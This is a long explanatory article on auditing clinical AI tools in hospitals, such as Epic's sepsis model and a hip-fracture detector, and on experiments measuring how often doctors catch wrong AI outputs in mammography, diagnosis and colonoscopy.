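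Epic released the second version in 2022. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four health systems and at every threshold. With sensitivity set to 60%, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one. Staff using the new version would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

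Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found that the first version performed badly, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on patients at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. This silent test avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so a tool can look more accurate when clinicians see its alerts.

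The results still depended on how the researchers defined sepsis and which patients they counted. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94 with a definition from Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with the one common in research and 0.85 with the one for public health surveillance. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. With the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 for everyone to 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A doctor can use clinical sense, without any programming, to see that a sprained ankle is easy to tell from sepsis and that the lower figure matters more when deciding about someone ill enough to stay in hospital.

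### The stages of an audit

Liu and colleagues divide an audit into stages and illustrate them with an audit of a system for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and co-author of the paper, did that audit.

The auditor first defines what the tool is for and what it should achieve. The hip system looks for fractures in the upper part of the thigh bone, and a positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team and more imaging if necessary. The hospital hopes for faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The developer must supply an official statement of intended use, but clinicians are better placed to judge whether it matches what the hospital plans to do. Clinicians also list outcomes that must never happen, and they need little statistical help at this stage.

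The auditor next lists possible failures, using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditor follows the patient's path through the hospital, notes what could go wrong before, during and after the tool's output, and scores each risk. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no harm and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The combined score ranks the risks but does not measure safety. Clinicians know which mistakes would hurt patients and which patients are unusual, but an engineer is more likely to know how an image might get cropped or converted before it reaches the model.

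Auditors often add a third score for how easily staff would notice a failure before it caused harm. Oakden-Rayner left it out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures in their normal work, so the scores would all have been about the same. This is discouraging for hospitals that rely on output review to catch such failures.

The auditor then gathers documents and data. The most useful are a description of the training data, a diagram of how data reach the model, earlier test results, and a set of cases with outputs and correct answers. The training data themselves are a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on them and still fail on new patients. Engineers or database staff usually have to extract the outputs, while clinicians judge whether the answers recorded as correct are in fact correct. In the hip audit, Oakden-Rayner had the model itself, which is more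 than most hospitals could expect.

The auditor starts by going through the false positives and false negatives one at a time, looking for something they share. The hip fracture system was wrong in only 2.5% of cases overall, but a surprising number of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The data had no label for these cases, so someone had to mark them. The system was wrong in 50% of them. It also missed some extremely obvious fractures, which a doctor relying on it to catch the subtle ones might not expect.

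An audit needs clinicians who can recognise Paget's disease on an X-ray and suspect that it affects the algorithm's accuracy. It also needs a statistician to check whether the patterns they find are real. Error rates from small groups are unreliable, and an auditor who checks enough groups will find one with poor results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a weak result in one group as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

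Some group comparisons are easy because the data already exist. Liu and colleagues reprint results for a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears) ranged from 73% to 92% across ten datasets. Other comparisons require new labels. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.94 among X-rays with chest drains and 0.77 among those without, a difference that was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87. The auditor can also try to provoke errors. In one such test, researchers showed that left-right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

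Finally, the hospital decides whether to add human checks, restrict the tool to certain patients or stop using it. The developer can retrain the model, but the hospital cannot. For the hip system, the audit recommended closer monitoring of false positives in patients with deformed thigh bones, and possibly excluding these patients if further checks confirmed the problem. Excluding them works only if staff can identify them before the tool reads the X-ray, and they may then get slower care than other patients.

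An algorithm's acceptable error rate also depends on how often doctors make the same mistake. Hospitals seldom measure this, but some screening programmes do, including the British ones for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease.

Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance and having the hospital switch the tool off if it falls below that level. Clinicians can say what level would be unsafe, and a statistician can work out how many cases are needed to tell a real decline from random variation. The audit ends with a written report and a date for the next audit. Because the risk scores use a fixed scale, the next auditor can see whether a known problem has got worse.

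### Altered images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington have given doctors a more direct way to see what an image model responds to. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023) examines five models meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. The team used generative AI to alter a picture of the skin until the model's output changed from benign to malignant or the reverse. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

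Some of the differences were reassuring, such as changes in pigment pattern, which dermatologists also use. Others, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, were not. A model that responds to colour balance may give a different answer when a clinic buys a new camera.

The dermatologists didn't have to read any code for this, but engineers had to build the image generator and fit it to each model. That probably requires more access to the model than a manufacturer would normally give a hospital. The method shows what can change a model's output but doesn't measure how often the output is wrong, so a hospital would still need to test the model on patients with known diagnoses. The method is most useful for deciding which groups to test. If the images suggest that skin texture affects the output, for example, the auditor could compare results by age.

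### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a hospital expects a tool to have a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of patients is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 patients.

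All 139 patients must have the condition, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have it. If 5% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 2,780 records to find 139. A doctor who takes five minutes per record to decide whether the patient had the condition would need 232 hours, more than six weeks of patient care at 35 hours a week.

| Test | Patients with the condition | Records to review | Hours at 5 minutes each |
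|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 232 |
| The same, within 10 points | 35 | 700 | 58 |
| Sensitivity near 60%, within 5 points | 369 | 7,380 | 615 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 5 points in each of four groups | 556 | 11,120 | 927 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, within 5 points, half the chosen records positive | 139 | 278 | 23 |

A mediocre tool takes more work to measure than a good one, as the third row shows. Testing by patient group takes even more. The figure for four groups assumes that the reviewer draws an equal number of records from each. If she draws records at random and one group makes up 10% of patients, she has to read about 27,800 records to find 139 people in that group with the condition, assuming it is as common there as in the other groups. A hospital could accept a margin of error of 10 percentage points for each group, which is enough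 to detect a failure as large as the hip system's 50% error rate but not a modest disadvantage.

The last row shows enriched sampling, in which the hospital first picks out patients whose diagnosis codes, test results or treatment suggest the condition. In this example, half of them have it. This cuts the work by 90%, but the sample will leave out most patients whose illness nobody recognised. If the tool misses them too, its sensitivity will look too high.

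Enriched sampling also makes alerts look more reliable than they are. If a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its alerts are right 90% of the time when half the patients have the condition, but only 32% of the time when 5% do. A statistician can correct for this if the reviewer has recorded how she chose the patients.

Existing labels save even more time. Dutta and colleagues wrote database queries that applied each definition of sepsis and checked the queries against 35 randomly chosen patient records. At five minutes per record, that check would take about three hours, while reading all 198,494 encounters would take over 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. But even if all 35 were right, as many as 8% of the labels could plausibly be wrong. Automatic labels also repeat any fault in the definition, such as counting untreated sepsis as no sepsis.

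### The hours behind a real audit

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Stanford researchers Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recorded how long it took them to audit two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. The estimates are meant to help doctors ask seriously ill patients in good time what care they want. One model was Epic's End-of-Life Index and the other was Stanford's own. The researchers tested both on cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, and also tested Epic's in primary care.

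Because waiting a year or more to see who died would have taken too long, the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care). "No" counted as a positive label. Each answer took a minute or two, much less than the five minutes assumed above, because the doctors already knew their patients.

The audit took 145 hours in primary care, 88 on the cancer wards and 111 in hospital medicine, an average of 115. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours on average, and working out the sample size took 15. In the two settings where the researchers had to ask colleagues for labels, sending the requests took about 24 hours, arranging gifts of chocolate for the doctors took another 24, and giving and recording the answers took about nine. Very little of the work therefore needed a doctor's judgement. But doctors' advice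 on how to approach colleagues helped the researchers get answers for 89% of the patients they asked about in primary care and 76% in hospital medicine.

Lu and colleagues spent about 40 of the 115 hours rewriting code and slides, so they think they could repeat the audit in 75. If doctors did all the work at their median wage, 115 hours would cost about $15,300 and 75 hours about $9,900. The $15,300 is somewhat more than the cost of reading a 20,000-line repository. Unlike a code review, a local validation also has to be repeated at each hospital.

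The length of the audits was a bigger obstacle than the hours of work they required. They took eight to ten months, partly because the researchers had to wait for colleagues and for access to data. For example, only employees with special permission could extract the Epic scores. Over that many months, a manufacturer might well replace the version being tested.

These hours come from one university hospital with unusually good data systems, and they cover a single round of testing. No comparable measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues do not report how much staff time it took to test the Epic sepsis model at four health systems. The staff time needed for continuous monitoring is even less certain. A hospital can still make a rough estimate. Epic's own prediction tools include scores for sepsis, sudden deterioration and readmission within 30 days,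 according to TechTarget. Auditing all three, at 75 hours each, would take 225 hours a year.

The Stanford audit also found that, on the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors had labelled positive, a sensitivity of 27%. It flagged two of the 22 positive cases among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the records listed as "Other", and none of the 13 among men in that group. Doctors would be unlikely to notice this pattern from individual outputs.

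Lu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the model's detection rate in these 13 cases, which can't be right as a measure of uncertainty. Their method repeatedly redraws samples from the same 13 cases, and since the model missed all of them, every redraw gives zero. A standard exact calculation gives 0% to 25%. If the model's 28 correct flags had fallen at random among the 105 cases, it would have missed all 13 only a little over 1% of the time. That is suspicious, but the researchers compared many groups, and some patients appear more than once. The finding justifies a larger test of this group and illustrates why an audit needs a statistician.

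The labels may also be unreliable. In earlier research on the "surprise" question, doctors' answers identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who went on to die. Some of the disagreement between the model and the doctors may therefore be the doctors' error. Stanford's own model had a much higher sensitivity of 89% on the cancer wards. However, the doctors there could see its flag, and one of the two oncologists who supplied the labels said he occasionally looked at it before answering.

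### Who can do the testing

In 2024, 70.7% of American hospitals using machine learning said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% a year earlier, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Fewer said they had checked for bias (56.9%, up from 45%) or monitored models after introducing them (58.1%).

These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. A six-month silent test and an afternoon of spreadsheet analysis could both count as an evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a national hospital survey question about testing with data from the respondent's "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because a larger one in the same system had done the testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive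 AI at US hospitals* reports that the American Hospital Association ran a newer survey from April to October 2025, with answers from 2,351 hospitals, so the 2024 figures may also be out of date.

If a hospital has an AI committee, that committee is the natural place to order an audit and act on it. Its clinicians can define the tool's purpose, rank the risks and decide whether an error rate is tolerable, but they need somebody else to extract and analyse the data. Liu and colleagues note that an audit combines clinical, computing and data skills that ordinary medical courses don't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging practice appoint a radiologist to audit its AI regularly, but suitable people are rare, as the small number of certified informaticians in the United States also suggests.

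A committee's records may also be too poor for an audit. Lu and colleagues surveyed ten people, mostly doctors, who would decide whether to use the models. All ten said that results by patient group would affect their decision. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits of this kind, and five named lack of access to data. If the records list patients' race wrongly, even a skilled analyst's comparison by race can miss a real difference or show a false one.

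Small hospitals lack patients as well as staff, so hiring a statistician would not shorten the time they need to collect enough cases. Mass General Brigham's silent test included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. In five and a half months, the two had a total of 102 sepsis cases under the research definition and 19 under the Medicare definition. If the cases were split evenly, each hospital would need about 15 months to collect 139 cases under the research definition and almost seven years under the Medicare definition.

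A shared assurance service, which tests tools on behalf of many hospitals, could solve part of this problem. It could work like the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, in which four health systems each analysed their own patients using the same definitions, and the researchers compared the results without moving patient data between sites. A service that supplied tested code and a ready-made plan might spare each hospital much of the 40 hours that Stanford spent on rewriting. It could also combine cases from dozens of small hospitals to look for faults in groups that are rare at any one of them.

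The service could not give every hospital the same answer, because the Epic model needed very different alert thresholds in different places. Each hospital would still have to run the tool on its own patients for a while and check a sample of the labels. A clinician and a database analyst could do this with some outside help.

Manufacturers could make these tests much easier. Liu and colleagues want them to include a way for hospitals to run their own, and a record system that already holds the scores and outcomes could produce a monthly table of missed cases and false alarms. The hospital should choose how to define the outcome, because Epic's definition made the first sepsis model look better than it was. A small independent hospital without this support has to rely on published results from hospitals that may not resemble it, and on its doctors to notice when an output is wrong.

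## How often clinicians catch a wrong output

A doctor who reviews an output has to notice that there is something to check, form her own view of the patient, compare that view with the output, look for more evidence if they disagree, and then accept the output or override it. An error can get through at any of these steps.

Experiments are the best way to see when doctors catch a wrong output, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Researchers usually make the AI wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, since a test with one error per hundred cases would need a huge number of readings. The results are therefore a better guide to what doctors do with a wrong output than to how many errors reach patients.

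### Cancers without a mark

The first step is hardest when the tool fails to mark an abnormality. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to assess 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers assessed them again with a commercial tool that marks and scores suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool was wrong in 28 of them, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

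The tool missed 14 cancers. A typical reader found about ten of them without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%). Eye tracking showed that readers also paused their gaze slightly less often on these cases when using AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The difference suggests that they searched less carefully but is too small to prove this.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared only 21% of these cases without AI, but 39% when the tool wrongly marked them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged without AI. Only two flagged it with AI, although the tool had put three marks on it. The marks had low scores of 10% and 35%, which readers may have found reassuring. A mark also gives the reader a specific area to examine and dismiss,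 whereas nothing prompts her to look again when the tool misses a cancer.

Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should focus on missing fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Doing both is hard because lowering a tool's threshold to catch more cancers normally adds marks.

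The study was small, and every reader did the round without AI first, so something other than the tool may have changed between rounds. Two-thirds of the test cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Still, a 32-point drop among experienced readers using a real product is worrying.

Doctors could also miss errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the AI drafts a yes that doesn't mention the disease. The draft reads well and contains no obviously false statement. To catch the error, the doctor has to think of the patient's kidneys or open the record, but may spend the effort on improving the tone instead. The mammography result suggests that doctors would often miss an omission like this, but drafted messages are a very different kind of output, so the rate could be higher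 or lower. A hospital could estimate its own rate by planting a few wrong drafts in a training exercise.

### Judging a mammogram with the answer on the screen

The second step is for the doctor to form her own view, which is difficult if she has already seen the AI's. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine follow-up, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The researchers showed them a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI system's. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

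The last two columns of the table apply the results to tools with different error rates. They use

expected accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with correct advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice,

where e is the share of suggestions that are wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong | Expected accuracy if 30% of advice is wrong | Expected accuracy if 5% is wrong |
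|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time. That figure is imprecise because there were only five of them. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale, which in practice could mean unnecessary tests.

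The radiologists had advice for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many they would have rated correctly alone. It therefore can't separate how much of the gap between cases with right and wrong advice comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what they managed without AI. So wrong advice probably caused at least part of the gap among the radiologists.

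AI tools for mammography have changed since 2023, but this has a limited effect on the result because the AI was fictional and the experiment measured how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, whatever its origin. A better tool would mainly lower the error rate, e. For very experienced radiologists, cutting e from 30% to 5% raises expected accuracy from 71% to 80%.

This calculation assumes that radiologists stay equally vigilant, but they may look less carefully when a tool is wrong in only one case in 20. Suppose very experienced radiologists became as easy to mislead as inexperienced ones and correctly rated only 19.8% of the cases in which the tool was wrong. With 5% of advice wrong, their overall accuracy would fall from 80.5% to 79.2%. A hospital that tracked overall accuracy would hardly notice, although its radiologists were catching fewer than half as many errors as before.

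Senior residents can resist wrong AI advice that misleads junior ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. Wrong estimates barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years, who scored 89.3% when the estimate was wrong and 90.7% when it was right. These senior residents also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, giving them a median rating of 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

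These senior residents probably resisted wrong AI output better than radiologists with over 15 years' experience because their task was easier. They read descriptions of what the scan showed instead of interpreting an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so they had clear evidence for rejecting a blatantly wrong number. The mammogram readers had to find the evidence in the image themselves while looking at a suggested answer.

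Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's. He also wants them to write a line whenever they overrule the tool or change their reading to match it. After a year, these notes would show where the tool tends to fail in their department. Both habits take little effort, but reading first may not be enough. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors who formed their own opinion first and those who saw the AI's first.

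### Whether explanations help

In the third step, the doctor compares her view with the output. An explanation could help her see where they differ, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

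Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Those who saw a single diagnosis scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw a list scored 2.5 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

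Their figures for wrong advice give this explanation little support. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. With a single diagnosis and little or no explanation, the rate was 25% to 31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting errors. It may have made them more willing to accept good advice, since they followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the single diagnosis.

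The step-by-step format also produced better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list and only the first item counted. Among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Much of the gain could therefore have come from better answers rather than from the explanations. The comparison doesn't prove that explanations are useless, though, because it leaves out the cases where the format changed whether the model was right.

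The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists the most, even though listing several diagnoses is normal medical practice and looks more cautious. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list feels complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility.

Explanations of an image-reading algorithm's output usually highlight the area that influenced it most. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong advice. According to a summary of the experiment, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of these misleading cases, and about half as often with highlighting. Less experienced radiologists benefited more from the highlighting, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead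 radiologists*.

A review of the field, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a less encouraging study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and highlighting. The difference between the two AI conditions was not significant. These scores combine cases where the AI was right and wrong, so highlighting could have helped with the wrong outputs without changing the scores much.

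Highlighting may work better than written reasoning because a radiologist can see at once that a highlighted area is normal tissue. But six readers are too few to settle this, and highlighting can't point out a cancer the tool missed. Doctors can also mistake supporting material for proof. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a citation made doctors much less likely to reject wrong advice.

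### Checking the model's background

A doctor who still disagrees with the output can look for more evidence, including evidence about the tool. The FDA expects clinicians to use information about a model's training data and validation this way. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do.

Between January and April 2023, thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue, for twelve fictional patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first saw a simulated clinical trial that always favoured red. They then saw a machine learning model's prediction for that patient, and only afterwards learned how the researchers had trained and validated the model.

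Most of the 32 physicians switched treatments when the model's prediction about survival contradicted the trial, before they knew anything about the model's quality. In one case, the model predicted no benefit from the red treatment, and 21 physicians switched to the blue one. In another, it also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 switched.

This may not have been a mistake. The researchers had invented both the trial and the model, so there was no correct treatment, and it can be reasonable to give a prediction for one patient more weight than an average over many. The interface encouraged this view by labelling the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level".

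The case of a patient with kidney disease and poor general health is a better test. He would not have qualified for the trial, and the model's training data included nobody like him. Twenty-three physicians switched to blue after seeing the model's prediction. When they then learned that the model had not been trained on such patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. One physician said in an interview that the information seemed like "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well overall.

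For three of the patients, physicians also learned whether the model had passed a further check, which tested whether it could reproduce the trial's results using records of comparable patients. Their confidence rose when the model passed and fell when it failed, but when the researchers asked them to describe the check, 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong. A doctor who responds to the result without understanding the check is relying on whoever ran it.

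All the participants were under 41, most were still in training, and they rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5 on average. More experienced oncologists, or doctors who have since become familiar with AI, might use the information better. But the participants were told explicitly that the model's training had not covered their patient, which is more help than most tools give. Hussain and colleagues would rather have regulators screen models first and interfaces warn about unusual patients than expect individual doctors to appraise every model.

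### Warnings from other AI models

Software can warn doctors that an output may be wrong. After the mammography experiment, lead author Thomas Dratsch suggested showing doctors the system's confidence level for each output, according to a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published as a preprint in June 2026, tested a related idea.

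The 72 physicians in the trial had all had AI training. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averaged from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

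This is encouraging, since an earlier trial had shown that AI training alone did not prevent physicians from following flawed advice. But it is unclear how much of the checking the physicians did. The three LLMs flagged recommendations that looked doubtful, a step at which doctors often fail. The physicians still had to work out what was wrong and find a better diagnosis. Researchers could measure the physicians' contribution by comparing them with an automatic system that replaces ChatGPT's answer with the other models' answer whenever the light is red. If that system scored as well as the physicians did, the three LLMs would account for most of the improvement.

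The deliberate errors may also have made the warnings seem better than they would be in practice. Other LLMs can probably spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, because they would not make it themselves. But models that learned from similar text are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes on its own. The light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor might be less likely to question the diagnosis than if she had seen no light.

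One practical advantage of a warning system over a doctor's vigilance is that a hospital can audit it. The hospital can run the system on a few hundred cases with known answers and count how many wrong outputs it flags.

### Good advice that doctors reject

When deciding whether to use an algorithm's output, a doctor can go wrong by accepting a bad output or rejecting a good one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors mostly made the second mistake. In the trial, 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult written cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

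Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Doctors were wrong at first on 178 answers where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of these (48%) after seeing its diagnosis.

Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors abandoned a correct answer because of GPT-5 in one of 69 cases, or 1.5%. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were right, so the 69 seem to be all of the correct ones, including many where GPT-5 was right too. The 1.5% therefore doesn't show that doctors caught nearly all of GPT-5's errors. If GPT-5 was wrong on 23% of the 69, as it was overall, only about 16 correct answers were at risk, and doctors abandoned about 6% of those. That rate is still low, but it is based on very few cases.

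Giving an answer first may have protected these doctors from the AI's errors, as Pesapane would expect, but it may also have made them less willing to change their minds. Oddly, the AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. This could be chance, or doctors who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answer. If they did, asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's output does not guarantee that they will think carefully.

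*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested Spanish family doctors in conditions closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. The gain might be smaller in normal practice, because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

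The simulation ran the assistant in the background even when doctors couldn't see it, which allows a comparison that most studies of wrong advice lack. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. Doctors would therefore have made the same error over a third of the time without seeing the suggestion, perhaps because the same misleading symptoms led both them and the assistant to the wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's effect than the 55.8% figure, although it was not statistically significant.

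If a study finds that doctors agreed with half of an AI's wrong outputs, some of those doctors may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. A warning about automation bias would not help them much, because they have no disagreement with the AI to investigate. They would need better medical knowledge or a second opinion that doesn't share the error.

### What happens in real care

A tool can mislead doctors on some cases and still help patients overall, if it helps more often than it misleads. Large trials in breast screening and colonoscopy suggest this is true of at least some image-reading tools.

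The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. If readers had been overlooking many cancers that the AI failed to mark, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group and 1.76 in the other.

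This is compatible with the study by Taib and colleagues, who deliberately collected cancers that a tool had missed. Such cancers are a small minority in practice, and a different tool or way of working could also change how readers behave. Readers in the MASAI trial may still have missed some cancers because they trusted the AI, but too few to outweigh the extra cancers found. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

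In colonoscopy, a tool marks possible growths on the live video, and the doctor can move the camera for a closer look. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients examined with such a tool and 40.4% of those examined without one. Checking the tool's output takes little effort because the doctor can get new evidence within seconds, which she can't do with a finished scan or a written case.

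Regular use of AI may weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Another colonoscopy study compared doctors' detection rates in procedures done without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, and the patients may have differed, so the cause is uncertain. If AI use caused the drop, doctors' independent judgement could get worse the longer they work with a good tool.

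These trials compared the results of doctors using AI with those of doctors working as usual. None recorded how often doctors caught a wrong output during care. The comparison is more important than the catch rate for deciding whether to use a tool, but it cannot show whether the doctor's review makes the tool safer.

### When the AI does better than its reviewer

A doctor's review improves accuracy only if she catches more errors than she introduces by rejecting good outputs. This gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good outputs to reject.

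Based on the mammography figures from Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists would be more accurate than someone who copied all of the tool's suggestions only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong. If 30% were wrong, the radiologists would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for copying. If 5% were wrong, they would be right about 80% of the time, almost 15 points below the 95% for copying.

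These numbers are rough, because a rating one step away from the right one counts as an error even if it makes little difference to the patient, and a missed cancer counts the same as an unnecessary recall. But trials with real models show the same pattern. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 alone scored almost 20 points higher than doctors who could see its suggestions. GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, and in the 2023 American trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 90%, more than the clinicians who worked with it.

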